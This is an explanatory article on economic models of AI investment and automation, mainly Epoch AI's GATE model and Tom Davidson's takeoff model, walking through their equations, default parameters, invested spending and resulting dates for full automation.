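# Economic models of AI investment, automation and growth, and the dates they give for full automation

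## How can a model of the economy give a date for full automation?

Economists and AI researchers use mathematical models of the world economy to study how artificial intelligence (AI) might take over human work and what would follow. Many of these are conditional scenario models, in which the modeller supplies the date or pace of AI progress and the equations give the economic consequences. In a smaller group, the economy itself produces AI progress. In these models, investment in AI determines how much work machines can do, the machines' work adds to output, and part of the added output is reinvested in AI. Modellers can therefore calculate a date for full automation, the point at which AI systems are able to do every economically valuable task, whether or not they are yet doing it.

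The research organisation Epoch AI published a detailed model of this kind, *GATE*, in March 2025. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. Economists call a quantity endogenous when the model determines it and exogenous when the modeller sets it.

### The loop

The calculation starts with the world's output, which economists measure as gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. GWP is about $110 trillion at the start of GATE's simulations. People consume most of it and put some into ordinary capital such as factories and roads. Another part buys AI chips and pays for research into better chips and algorithms.

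Chips perform computing operations, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Better algorithms achieve more with each operation. Effective compute, measured in effective FLOP, is the number of operations multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling either one doubles effective compute. Developers use some of it as training compute, which is needed once to create a model, and the rest as inference compute, which is needed each time the model does work.

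These models treat labour as a continuous line of tasks, ordered by how hard they are to automate. More training compute lets AI automate tasks further along the line. Epoch AI does not specify where real jobs fall on it. Inference compute also extends automation a little, but it mainly supplies labour on tasks that AI can already do. GATE measures that labour in digital workers, dividing the inference compute given to a task by the compute needed to match one human at it. In Epoch AI's default settings, matching a human for a year takes 10^15 effective FLOP at the easiest task and 10^24 at the hardest. Epoch AI assumes that 10^28 FLOP a year was available for running AI at the start of 2025. That would supply ten trillion digital workers at the easiest task, or ten thousand at the hardest if AI could do that task at all.

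Automation raises output, and higher output can pay for more chips and research, which allow further automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the output in this loop can be national income or the revenue of a single AI company that buys computing power with its earnings.

### Distance and speed

To get a date from the loop, a modeller has to set a threshold for full automation. Epoch AI assumes by default that training a system able to do every task takes 10^36.5 effective FLOP. It took this central figure from a 2020 study by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the requirement from the human brain and from evolution. The largest training run at the start of the simulation uses 5 × 10^25, which is almost 11 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below the threshold. Over the first 45% of those orders of magnitude, more compute automates no additional tasks.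 The remaining six or so, from the start of noticeable automation to full automation, are called the FLOP gap.

The time to full automation is the remaining gap in training compute divided by the rate at which compute grows. If training compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, roughly the trend Epoch AI cites, it would close the gap of 11 orders of magnitude in about 22 years. At one order a year, it would take 11 years. Both estimates leave out what longer inference can add. The economic model supplies the growth rate, which changes from year to year with how much people spend, what the money buys and how far automation has already enlarged the budget.

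The model calculates the date, but the threshold for full automation is still an assumption. Epoch AI's own range for that threshold runs from 10^33 to 10^41, a difference of eight orders of magnitude, or 16 years at half an order of magnitude a year.

### Saving, research and tasks

Most of the economics in these models is older than modern AI. The account of saving comes from a growth model that Frank Ramsey began in 1928 and David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans completed in the 1960s. In it, a social planner, an imagined decision-maker, allocates all output (and, in GATE, all compute) to maximise people's discounted welfare. A dollar invested today means less consumption now and more later. The planner weighs the two, giving somewhat less weight to consumption because it is later, and less to an extra dollar when people are already rich. The amount of AI investment in the model is therefore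 the amount that maximises welfare. *GATE* uses a planner partly to avoid arbitrary choices about how the markets for AI are organised.

For research the models draw on a law that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the notation of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), with A for the level of technology and L for research labour, it comes to

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

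where δ, λ and β are constants. The A^β underneath captures ideas becoming harder to find: the more technology has advanced, the more research each further percentage point takes. Steady progress then requires a research effort that itself keeps growing, and over the long run A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of L. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. GATE applies the same form twice, to chips and to algorithms, with research spending in the place of research labour.

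The idea of modelling production as a set of tasks goes back to a 1998 paper by Joseph Zeira. Machines do the tasks that have been automated, and people do the rest. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, sets out a version in which output per person grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), where g is the rate at which technology improves and α is the share of tasks that machines do. With g at 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks and 3% when they do two thirds. This does not fit history well, because automation advanced through most of the twentieth century while growth rates and capital's share of income stayed roughly level.

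Aghion and his co-authors fixed this by making the tasks complements. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and modellers often write it as the substitution parameter ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is below one, ρ is negative and too little of one task limits what the others can produce. For example, a hospital with limitless diagnosis and no nurses treats few patients. GATE allows only negative values of ρ.

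### One round, with invented numbers

The figures in this example are made up. An economy produces 100 units a year and spends 2% of output on AI. It has an average of one human worker per task. AI does the easiest 20% of tasks, with ten digital workers on each, and all the humans have moved to the other 80%, which gives 1.25 of them per task. If ρ is −1, total labour is one divided by the sum of two terms, one for the automated tasks and one for the rest. Each term is the share of tasks divided by the workers per task. The sum is 0.2/10 + 0.8/1.25 = 0.66, so total labour is about 1.52.

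Now suppose that every 10 units of spending raise effective compute tenfold, and that each tenfold rise automates another tenth of tasks. At 2 units a year, automating the next tenth takes five years. AI then does 30% of tasks, humans concentrate on the other 70%, and the sum becomes 0.3/10 + 0.7/1.43 = 0.52. Total labour rises by 27% to 1.92. If ordinary capital stays the same and labour has a weight of 0.6 in production, output rises by 15%. AI investment, still 2% of output, rises to 2.3 units a year, so automating the following tenth takes 4.3 years.

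| Tasks automated | Output | AI spending a year | Years to the next tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 115 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 40% | 135 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 160 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 60% | 193 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 234 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 278 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 310 | 6.2 | 1.6 |

Full automation arrives after about 24 years. Had spending stayed at 2 units a year, it would have taken 40. Nobody entered either number.

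The toy model also shows how sensitive such dates are to its assumptions. The wait falls to 12 years if spending is 4% of output instead of 2%, and grows to nearly 49 years if each tenfold rise costs twice as much. Adding digital workers to tasks that AI already does helps very little at first. Starting with a thousand per task instead of ten would raise total labour by only 3%, because the tasks still done by humans limit the total.

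The 2% in this example is arbitrary, and a Ramsey planner who could foresee output tripling would probably invest more. The example also assumes that doubling the spending doubles the speed, which real chip factories would not allow. GATE therefore includes an adjustment cost, the extra cost of expanding a stock of machines or chips quickly instead of slowly.

### When labour can accumulate

The toy model kept the number of digital workers per task fixed. Letting that number grow changes how the economy grows. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, trace this to the fact that capital accumulates with output and labour does not. A country can save and build twice as many machines, but it can't double its workers the same way, so the extra machines soon run short of people to work with. Lasting growth has therefore depended on technology that makes workers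 more productive, by about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution.

A chip that does a person's work removes the shortage of labour, because output can be used to buy more chips. In the extreme case, machines can replace people everywhere and output is Y = AK + BL, where K is capital, L is human labour, B is the productivity of that labour, and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Reinvestment makes output grow exponentially even if A is fixed, and the growth rate rises if A improves. Aghion and colleagues get a similar result from the task model. Once machines do every task, output is AK, and the growth rate depends directly on the saving rate multiplied by A.

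Research strengthens the effect. In semi-endogenous models, doubling labour and capital doubles output even if technology stays the same. Better technology raises output further, because everyone can use the same idea at once. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that these increasing returns generally produce explosive growth once reinvested output can increase the stock of labour. Growth is usually called explosive when gross world product rises by more than 30% a year, enough to double it in under three years. Some theorists call growth explosive whenever its rate keeps rising, even while growth is still slow.

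There are two standard objections to predictions of explosive growth. The first, which Aghion and colleagues themselves point out, is that if people must still do even a few essential tasks, and tasks are complements, scarce human labour eventually limits growth and keeps it from exploding. The second is that land and natural resources cannot be accumulated. In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, a fixed factor with a 5% share of income does stop growth from accelerating forever, but full automation still raises the steady growth rate more than tenfold. The resource objection is therefore weaker than it first sounds, at least while that share stays small, whereas the objection about essential tasks applies at every stage before full automation.

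### Integrated assessment

Epoch AI calls GATE an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics. Such models follow the pattern of DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus developed from the early 1990s. In DICE, a Ramsey growth model determines output and the resulting carbon emissions. A few equations from climate science convert the emissions into warming, and a damage function converts warming into lost output. Saving and emission cuts are then solved for together in a single optimisation. Specialists in each field have far better models of their own part, but joining simple ones lets a user change one assumption, such as the cost of clean energy, and see how the rest of the model responds.

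GATE has the same structure. One module turns investment into effective compute, a second turns compute into automated tasks, and a third turns automation into output, consumption and new investment. This loop speeds up growth, whereas the climate loop in DICE slows it, because more output causes more warming and warming reduces output. An early error in GATE's loop can therefore grow with each round.

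*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI investment to a version of the DICE climate-economy model and solves for the best share of output to invest in AI. That share first falls, because returns to research fade as ideas become harder to find, and much later rises, because the gains from automation build up slowly.

Such results are comparisons between scenarios. Epoch AI says that GATE's outputs are conditional forecasts, not its own view of the future, and it considers the broad patterns more reliable than the numbers. It also warns that the numerical optimiser can go wrong for some settings.

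### From Nordhaus to the papers of 2026

Nordhaus also made an early attempt to date an economic take-off, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015; journal version 2021). He built a growth model in which information capital can replace labour, and ran seven tests on American data. Five were negative, and extrapolating the other two put growth of 20% a year a century or more away. He projected trends in capital's share of income but did not model what it takes to build a capable AI system. Tom Davidson did so in a 2023 report on AI takeoff speeds for the foundation Open Philanthropy. As *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains, he combined Cotra's compute estimates with the task model of Aghion, Jones and Jones. Epoch AI programmed his model and ran its simulations, and two years later released GATE, in which a planner controls saving and investment. The 2026 papers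 focus on AI that improves AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for ever-rising growth from two feedback loops, one running through research and the other through the economy that funds it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) replaces the usual assumption that AI research is fully automated with the speed at which it is being automated, which people can already observe.

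## How does the GATE model turn spending into automated work?

In each simulated year, GATE's planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, research into better chips, and research into better software. The last three each increase effective compute in a different way.

### From dollars to effective compute

The chip stock, Q, is the number of operations that all AI chips together can perform in a year. Its yearly change is

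change in Q = H × I − 0.3 × Q

where I is the money that actually ends up in chips and H is hardware efficiency, the operations a year that one dollar of chips can perform. Epoch AI sets H at 10^18 for the start of 2025. It based this on Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 operations a second and cost around $40,000. The 0.3 is the share of chips that wears out each year. It comes from the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose 18,688 graphics processors lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. Some of the planner's chip budget never becomes chips, because the adjustment cost takes a share that rises steeply with the speed of expansion.

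Research raises H. It also raises software efficiency, S, which starts at 1 and measures how many operations with early-2025 software one operation is worth. Both follow Jones's research law, with a ceiling added:

growth rate = θ × level^(−φ) × spending^λ × (distance left to the ceiling ÷ distance at the start)

The distances are in orders of magnitude. The exponent λ is 0.14 for both hardware and software, so doubling a research budget speeds progress by only 10%. Epoch AI got 0.14 by multiplying 0.4 by 0.35. Data on the chess program Stockfish suggested that progress rises with research labour to the power 0.4, and the factor of 0.35 allows for extra money partly bidding up the price of research instead of buying more of it. The constant θ is chosen to give starting growth rates of 27.5% a year for hardware with $100 billion of research spending and 70% a year for software with $5 billion.

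Hardware has a ceiling of 10^23 operations a year per dollar, five orders of magnitude above the starting point. Epoch AI derived this ceiling from the least energy that today's type of chip could need per operation, assuming electricity at a tenth of its current price. The software ceiling is closer to a guess. An argument from image recognition suggested ten orders of magnitude of possible improvement, and a comparison with the computation a human needs to grow up suggested twelve. Epoch AI chose four, about as much as the field had gained since 2014. Each tenfold improvement therefore lowers the growth rate by a fifth of its initial value for hardware and a quarter for software, on top of the slowdown from φ.

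For several defaults, the tables in *GATE* disagree with the explanatory text beside them. The online documentation and the paper's own arithmetic settle these four:

| Default | In the paper's tables | In the paper's text | Value in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ for software | 0.0625 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Ceiling on software efficiency | 10^4 | 10^5 | 10^4 |
| Initial software research a year | $5 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
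| FLOP gap, as a share of the distance to full automation | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The discrepancy over φ, which controls how fast ideas become harder to find, has larger consequences. The paper gives φ as 0.0769 for hardware and 0.32 for software. These values are 0.4, the exponent for research labour, divided by estimated returns to research of 5.2 and 1.25. The documentation instead gives 5.2 and 1.25 as the ratio λ/φ. With λ at 0.14, φ is then about 0.027 for hardware and 0.11 for software.

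If software becomes ten times more efficient, the planner would need nearly 200 times the research budget to keep it improving at the same rate under the paper's φ, and about six times under the documentation's, ignoring the ceiling. According to Epoch AI, progress can accelerate as investment grows if the ratio is above one, but slows down if it is below one. The ratio for software is 1.25 in the documentation and 0.44 in the paper. The interactive version probably follows the documentation, which lists the ratio among its settings.

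Effective compute, C, is Q multiplied by S. A better algorithm improves every chip already in use, whereas a better chip design helps only the chips bought afterwards. In the full equation,

change in C = C × (growth rate of S) − 0.3 × C + H × S × I

the first term is the software gain on existing chips, the second is wear, and the third is new chips. At the start software improves by 70% a year and chips wear out at 30%, so effective compute would grow for a while even if nobody bought a chip.

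GATE also limits the usable chip stock to below 2 × 10^38 operations a year, because computing produces heat. The most efficient chips of the present type could perform roughly that many operations on 1% of the energy that the Earth gives off. The stock starts ten orders of magnitude lower, so the limit has no effect on the early decades.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

The planner splits effective compute between training and inference. GATE treats training as one continuous run and adds each year's training compute to it. No AI company works quite like this, but the simplification matters little while training compute grows fast. If it triples every year, the latest year accounts for two thirds of the total.

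Inference can make up for some missing training. A chess engine plays better if it searches for longer, and a language model gives better answers if it writes many and picks the best. In GATE's default settings, two orders of magnitude of inference replace one order of training. The trade stops at five orders of inference, because a model that is too small for a task can't do it however long it runs. Writing C_T for the size of the training run so far, the most that AI can do depends on

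capability = C_T × (10^5)^(1/2) ≈ 316 × C_T

In GATE, longer inference lets a system attempt tasks that would otherwise need a training run 316 times as large. The planner decides for each task whether to use longer inference, so easy tasks still take little compute.

Capability then determines the share of tasks, f, that AI can do:

- Below 10^30.6 effective FLOP, f stays at its starting value of 10%.
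- Between 10^30.6 and 10^36.5, f rises in a straight line against the logarithm of capability. Each tenfold increase automates about another 15% of tasks.
- From 10^36.5 upwards, f is 100%.

*GATE* infers its starting value of 10% from the share of world output spent on computing, which had reached about 0.1% by the 2000s. The value is not a count of what AI could do in 2025. If it were zero, chips would have no economic use at the start of the simulation.

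The largest training run at the start, 5 × 10^25, has a capability of 1.6 × 10^28 once inference is included. It has to grow about 230-fold before AI can do any new tasks. Including inference lowers the training run needed for full automation from 10^36.5 to 10^34. If training compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, full automation would take about 17 years instead of 22.

Being able to do a task is one thing and doing it cheaply is another. The compute that one digital worker needs for a year is

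compute per worker = 10^(15 + 9i) × penalty

where i is the task's position on the line, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. Epoch AI took the lower end from optical character recognition, one of the first tasks that neural networks automated. Reading a character took about a million operations, and a system reading twenty characters a second would use a little under 10^15 a year. The upper end comes from a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. Epoch AI raised this by between one and two orders of magnitude, on the grounds that the brain is unusually efficient.

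The penalty multiplies the computation a digital worker needs when inference has to make up for insufficient training. If the training run is big enough for the task, the penalty is 1. Otherwise it is the square of the factor by which the run is too small. For example, the task halfway along the line needs a training run of about 10^33.2 effective operations. With a run of that size, a digital worker needs 3 × 10^19 effective operations a year. With a run a tenth as large, the same worker needs a hundred times as many. If the run is more than 316 times too small, AI can't do the task.

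Training is a fixed cost and inference is a running cost, so a smaller model with long inference may be better when only a few digital workers are needed for a hard task. Needing billions of them is a reason to train a larger model first.

Because tasks are complements, the planner gives more inference compute to automated tasks that need more compute per AI worker, though not enough to equalise the number of workers across tasks. With the default settings, a task that needs a hundred times as much compute per worker gets about six times the compute and ends up with a sixteenth of the workers.

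### From tasks to output

Humans and digital workers on the same task simply add up. GATE then combines all tasks into a single quantity of effective labour, E:

E = (average over all tasks of workers^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The default for ρ is −0.65, so the tasks with the fewest workers limit the total. The model starts with 3.6 billion human workers, and their number grows by 0.25% a year. By default, people whose tasks AI takes over move immediately and at no cost to tasks that still need humans. An optional setting instead keeps them in their old tasks permanently.

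Output, Y, comes from a Cobb-Douglas function, the standard form in growth economics, in which each input carries a fixed exponent:

Y = A × E^0.65 × K^0.35

K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, worth $450 trillion at the start. It wears out at 6.5% a year and has a milder adjustment cost than chips. A is a constant, set so that the model's first-year output matches the real world's.

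Doubling effective labour alone raises output by 57%, while doubling both labour and capital doubles output. An economy with plenty of digital workers therefore still has to build factories and offices to make much use of them, so the planner has to divide investment between digital workers and physical capital.

Users can add a fixed factor, F, to represent land or natural resources. Its exponent is zero by default, so it does not affect the standard results. With an exponent of 0.1, taken from labour's share, doubling both labour and capital would raise output by 87% instead of 100%.

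### What the planner chooses, and how the computer finds it

The planner sets seven shares for each year to maximise discounted welfare. Five divide output among its uses, and two divide compute between training and inference. Each group must sum to one, so the planner has five free choices a year.

Given the training run and the total inference compute, a formula gives the single best way to spread digital workers over the automated tasks. Human workers who can move freely should spread evenly over the tasks that are not automated.

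No formula gives the best path for the five remaining choices, so the program searches for it by gradient descent, the same general method that developers use to train neural networks. The search goes as follows:

1. The program starts with a guess for every share in every year.
2. It simulates the economy under that guess, one year at a time, and calculates total welfare.
3. It works out how a small change in each share would affect welfare, and adjusts all of them in the direction that raises it.
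4. It repeats this until further changes make almost no difference or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

The results cover 80 years, but the program optimises over 160, which means adjusting 800 numbers. If it optimised over only 80, the planner would stop replacing chips and factories in the last years and consume everything instead, because nothing after year 80 would count. The extra decades move this distortion past the years the results cover. According to *GATE*, going beyond 160 years made a negligible difference. The program also divides the line of tasks into 20 pieces for assigning digital workers and 100 for adding up total labour.

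This kind of search can get stuck on a path that is better than its neighbours but not the best. As a check, the program solves the problem again under much simpler rules, with a single set of shares for each phase of automation. If the simple plan gives higher welfare than the detailed one, the detailed search has missed a better path. A second check changes the welfare formula at very high levels of consumption, where the original is so flat that it gives the search little guidance. Epoch AI also advises users who see a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether it persists.

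The planner in the standard version knows the automation function in advance, including that every task can eventually be automated with enough compute. It therefore chooses a complete plan for the 150 years at the start. Optional add-ons make the planner uncertain about how far automation can go, or make it undervalue research.

### One dollar, from chip to output

In the first year, with all settings at their defaults, an extra dollar of chip spending adds only about 24 cents' worth of chips if the year's other purchases just replace the chips that wear out. The adjustment cost takes up the rest. The added chips perform 2.4 × 10^17 operations a year, and effective compute rises by the same amount because S is still 1.

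If the whole dollar went to the easiest task, it would supply about 240 digital workers. If it went to the hardest task in the automated tenth, it would supply about 30. Divided optimally among the automated tasks, it would add about 55 cents to the year's output. In a faster expansion, with purchases as large as the existing stock of chips, the dollar would buy less than 4 cents' worth of chips and add about 8 cents of output.

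Returns from inference diminish quickly. Each automated task already has thousands of digital workers for every human on an ordinary task, so even an unlimited supply of digital workers would raise world output by only 0.03%, or about $35 billion a year.

If the planner uses the same chips for training, they add nothing to output at first, because the training run is still too small to automate any new task. Once capability passes 10^30.6, the next tenfold increase raises the automated share from 10% to 25%. If there is enough inference compute to perform the newly automated tasks, output rises by about 36% even without new factories. The prospect of gains this large justifies buying chips years before they earn back their cost.

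A dollar spent on software research would be comparable to a dollar spent on chips. In the first year, it adds about 2 × 10^17 effective operations across the existing stock of chips. The improvement also applies to every chip bought later and does not depreciate.

### Full automation and afterwards

In GATE, full automation means that capability has reached 10^36.5, whether or not AI is cheaper than people or available in large numbers. If training has reached only 10^34 and inference covers the rest, one digital worker on the hardest task uses 10^29 effective operations a year. An economy with 10^34 effective operations a year could run at most 100,000 such workers. The economic effects of automating the last tasks may therefore come some time after the model's date for full automation.

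Once AI can do every task, the compute going into training falls to zero. Epoch AI explains that training is valuable in the model mainly because it extends automation to more tasks, and by then none are left. According to the formula for the compute needed to run AI, a larger training run would still reduce the penalty on the hardest tasks until the run reaches 10^36.5, after which more training has no effect in the model.

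Real developers would probably continue, since there may be valuable work that no human can do. Epoch AI accepts this and warns that GATE's predictions are likely to be poor near and after full automation. Growth in the model also tends to level off at that stage, because output then depends on accumulating chips and capital while A stays constant.

### What the model leaves out

GATE keeps A constant, which excludes all technological progress outside AI. In the model, new medicines, better materials and improved management do not raise productivity, even when AI discovers them. By itself, this omission makes GATE's growth figures too low. GATE omits this progress for a mathematical reason. If AI could raise productivity in general, output would grow without bound under many settings, and a planner who adds up future welfare would have no well-defined best plan.

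AI researchers do not appear in the research equations either. Those equations take spending as their input, so AI speeds up AI research only by making the world richer and its research budgets larger.

The GATE model also leaves out data. Enough compute and good enough algorithms will automate any task in the model, whether or not there is suitable training data. *GATE* acknowledges that this could make its dates too early, especially for tasks that a system has to learn through physical experiments, where data is expensive to collect. The launch post for *GATE* adds that the model lets software replace people at every task without robots or other equipment, which it would often need in practice.

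GATE also omits a limit on the size of training runs that comes from communication between chips. Chips in a large run have to exchange data constantly, and some steps must wait for others to finish. Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, and David Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that these delays could severely limit training beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Even with software at its ceiling, the 10^36.5 effective FLOP required for full automation is 10^32.5 actual operations, which is above that whole range. Relying on inference as much as possible lowers the requirement to 10^30, which is still within the range. Adding this limit to GATE could delay full automation or prevent it under the default settings.

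Finally, GATE has no markets. A single planner makes every decision, so there are no AI companies that might race each other, hold back a product or use their market power. There are also no wages, prices or interest rates, which makes the model harder to test. Real market prices reflect what people expect, so a version of GATE that produced prices could be compared with them long before anyone knew whether its date for full automation was right.

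## Who decides how much is invested in AI, and on what grounds?

In GATE, a planner decides how much to spend on AI, knowing in advance what the money will achieve. In other models, AI spending grows at a rate the modeller sets, or depends on the revenue AI has already earned. GATE's figure for AI spending can differ from theirs by tens of trillions of dollars a year.

### What the planner maximises

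In *GATE*, welfare is the sum over all future years of

e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

where t is the number of years from now, c is consumption per person, and g is population growth, 0.25% a year. The discount rate, β, is 5%. Epoch AI subtracts population growth from it because more people will be alive to enjoy later consumption.

The remaining constant, η, determines how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Its default is 1.45, so an extra dollar is worth 37% as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Epoch AI started from a survey of 2,735 estimates of how willing households are to postpone spending. The American estimates implied an η of about 1.7, but Epoch AI chose a lower value because people in richer countries seem more willing to postpone spending, and the simulated world gets rich quickly.

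Together, β and η fix the return an investment must earn before the planner gives up consumption for it:

required return = 5% + 1.45 × growth rate of consumption per person

If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, the required return is 7.9%. If AI pushed growth to 20%, it would be 34%.

This planner invests enormous amounts in AI because of the expected returns, not because it is especially patient. Epoch AI chose a discount rate of 5% because developed countries discount future consumption at 3% to 7% a year. Those rates already allow for people getting richer, whereas in GATE that allowance comes on top of the 5%, so the planner discounts future consumption by more than 5% a year when people are getting richer.

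### Why the planner spends $25 trillion in the first year

With GATE's default settings, the planner puts 24% of world output into AI in 2025. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on GATE, give the amount as $25 trillion in *AI and explosive growth redux*. In the model's starting data, the world spends about $200 billion a year on AI chips and $105 billion on research, so the planner immediately raises the total about eightyfold.

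Potlogea and Ho attribute this to how much full automation would be worth. The world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year, and AI would take over much of that work under full automation. Suppose that spending $25 trillion now brought full automation forward by one year, and that the year gained was worth $50 trillion when it came. At a required annual return of 7.9%, the investment would pay off if that year were no more than nine years away. At 34%, the limit would be a little over two years. GATE's calculation also includes the higher output that earlier automation brings in later years.

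The planner counts only the extra output, regardless of whether it goes to workers or the owners of AI. The $50 trillion wage bill is still a fair guide to the size of that output. In GATE, adding an AI workforce equal to the human one would raise output by about $63 trillion a year.

Economists have a standard argument for using a planner's choices to predict what markets will do. If markets are competitive, investors foresee the returns, and whoever pays for an investment gets all of its benefits, then people acting separately make the same investments as the planner. Epoch AI thinks the planner's path may be a reasonable forecast if the main markets are competitive. Its model has two optional add-ons, one for research benefits that investors can't keep for themselves and one for uncertainty about how far automation can go.

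### Two attempts to restrain the planner

The first add-on is the R&D wedge. When one company discovers a better training method, its rivals soon learn it too, so the company has less reason to pay for the next discovery. To represent this, the user of GATE sets a number ξ, and the planner treats each dollar of research as only 1/ξ of a dollar. The planner bases its plan on this underestimate and keeps to it even when research turns out more productive than expected.

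Epoch AI expected research spillovers to be a large source of upward bias in its results. Yet Potlogea and Ho found that the wedge barely changes first-year investment, and they used a ξ of 10 in their simulations. Part of the reason is probably that progress in GATE depends so weakly on research spending. Counting a dollar as ten cents lowers the expected rate of progress by only 28%. (The paper's formula for the marginal return seems to be missing a division by ξ. Taken literally, it would make research look more rewarding.)

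The wedge also doesn't apply to spending on chips. A company that builds a data centre can't keep all the benefits either, because competition forces it to sell AI labour for less than the work is worth to customers. The wedge's small effect is therefore only weak evidence that these uncaptured benefits matter little to investors.

The uncertainty add-on gives the planner several possible ceilings on automation, each with a probability. Potlogea and Ho used a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it can eventually do all of them. The planner can't tell which is true until AI can do 30% of tasks, which under the default settings happens at a capability of about 10^31.9 effective FLOP. Epoch AI always makes the optimistic case true, so the planner's doubts only delay investment.

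With this uncertainty added to the wedge, first-year investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion, which is still far above real spending. One reason is that even the pessimistic case is lucrative in GATE. In the default simulation, economic growth can exceed 20% a year by the time AI does 30% of tasks. Another is that the planner is uncertain only about the ceiling, while real investors also don't know how much compute each further step will take.

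Potlogea and Ho suggest other reasons why real investors spend so much less. Investors may expect regulation or special taxes on AI profits, be unsure what it will cost to automate physical work, follow the crowd, or assume that life will go on as normal. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main reason, and accept that investors may know something the model leaves out. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI might do. But an error in the model would explain the gap just as well.

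### Davidson's rules for spending

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) chose the growth rates of spending himself. His full takeoff model has separate production functions for goods and services, for hardware research and for software research. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, and together they determine the capital, compute and automation at the start of the next time step.

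The date in this model is for automating cognitive tasks, which include everything the human brain does in a job and all work that people could do remotely. Equipment does a fixed share of the other tasks, and neither people nor AI can replace it. Davidson counts a task as automated if handing it to AI would be profitable, organisations could adapt within a year, and there is enough compute to replace everyone who does it. GATE's full automation also covers physical work, but it doesn't require enough compute to replace any workers.

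Davidson expects investment to speed up at a "wake-up", when the relevant people notice how much AI could be worth. He places this at the point where AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. He values automating 20% of them at about $10 trillion a year, so 6% would be worth about $3 trillion a year.

Before the wake-up, the labour and capital in hardware research grow by about 4% a year, and the labour in software research by about 20%. Afterwards, the rates are 17% and 25%. Spending on AI chips worldwide doubles about every three years. Davidson based these rates on the history of the chip industry, the time it takes to build a chip factory, the expansion of munitions production in wartime, and American defence and space research after the Second World War. They are estimates of how fast an industry can grow when demand suddenly surges, and are not based on a calculation of profit.

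The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of four quantities. After the wake-up, they grow at these rates:

| Quantity | Multiplied each year by | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI chips used for the largest run | 2.05 | 0.31 |
| World spending on AI chips | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| Operations per dollar of chips, at first | 1.26 | 0.10 |
| Software efficiency | 1.36 | 0.13 |

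Davidson says the chip share triples every year, but his 72% growth rate amounts to a doubling. The four quantities add up to a little over 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, but he gives the total as about 0.7.

The largest training run's share of the world's chips can't keep rising. Davidson expects it to reach about 10% within a few years of the wake-up, after which training compute grows by around 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. In his model, hardware improves slowly at first because progress depends on cumulative research spending. When growth in yearly spending rises from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to start growing by 10% a year. He also caps spending on the largest run and on hardware research at about 1% of world output each. In his simulations, AI can usually do every cognitive task before training runs reach that cap.

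AI affects its own funding in this model mainly by enlarging the economy. The share of world output spent on training follows a set path, so if economic growth rises from 3% to 7%, training spending also grows four percentage points faster. AI also does some of the research.

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. This gap is measured from a different starting point than the FLOP gap in GATE. By a simple calculation, crossing it would take about eight years at the speeds in the table. The full model, which adds further bottlenecks, gives about 12 years if AI contributes nothing, and about five if AI's work in research and the wider economy is included.

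With his best guesses for every setting, AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks in 2044. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with settings drawn at random from the ranges he considered plausible:

| Share of simulations | All cognitive tasks automatable by |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 |
| 20% | 2032 |
| 50% | 2043 |
| 80% | 2070 |

In at least a tenth of them it did not happen before 2100. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a slightly later median of 2045. When Davidson lowered his median estimate of the computation needed for training with 2020 algorithms from about 10^36 to 10^31 operations, the median date moved to 2033.

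In her 2020 forecast, Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow by only 3% a year once it reached about $200 billion. Davidson assumes faster growth, and estimates that this brings the date forward by about two years compared with Cotra's forecast. He estimates that help from AI before full automation brings it forward by about six years.

He calls his treatment of investment "hacky" because it leaves out what investors stand to gain. If investors concluded tomorrow that full automation was five years away, spending in his model wouldn't change until AI could do 6% of cognitive tasks. Spending also wouldn't slow down if they came to expect AI progress to stall.

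### Revenue as finance and as a gauge

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a company pays for computing power out of its revenue, so the model doesn't need a planner or a fixed growth rate to determine investment. Suppose the company reinvests a constant share of revenue and its chips never wear out. The percentage growth rate of its computing power then rises only if doubling the stock of computing power more than doubles revenue, and falls if doubling the stock raises revenue by only half. The company can invest faster for a while by borrowing, but only if lenders believe that future revenue will repay them.

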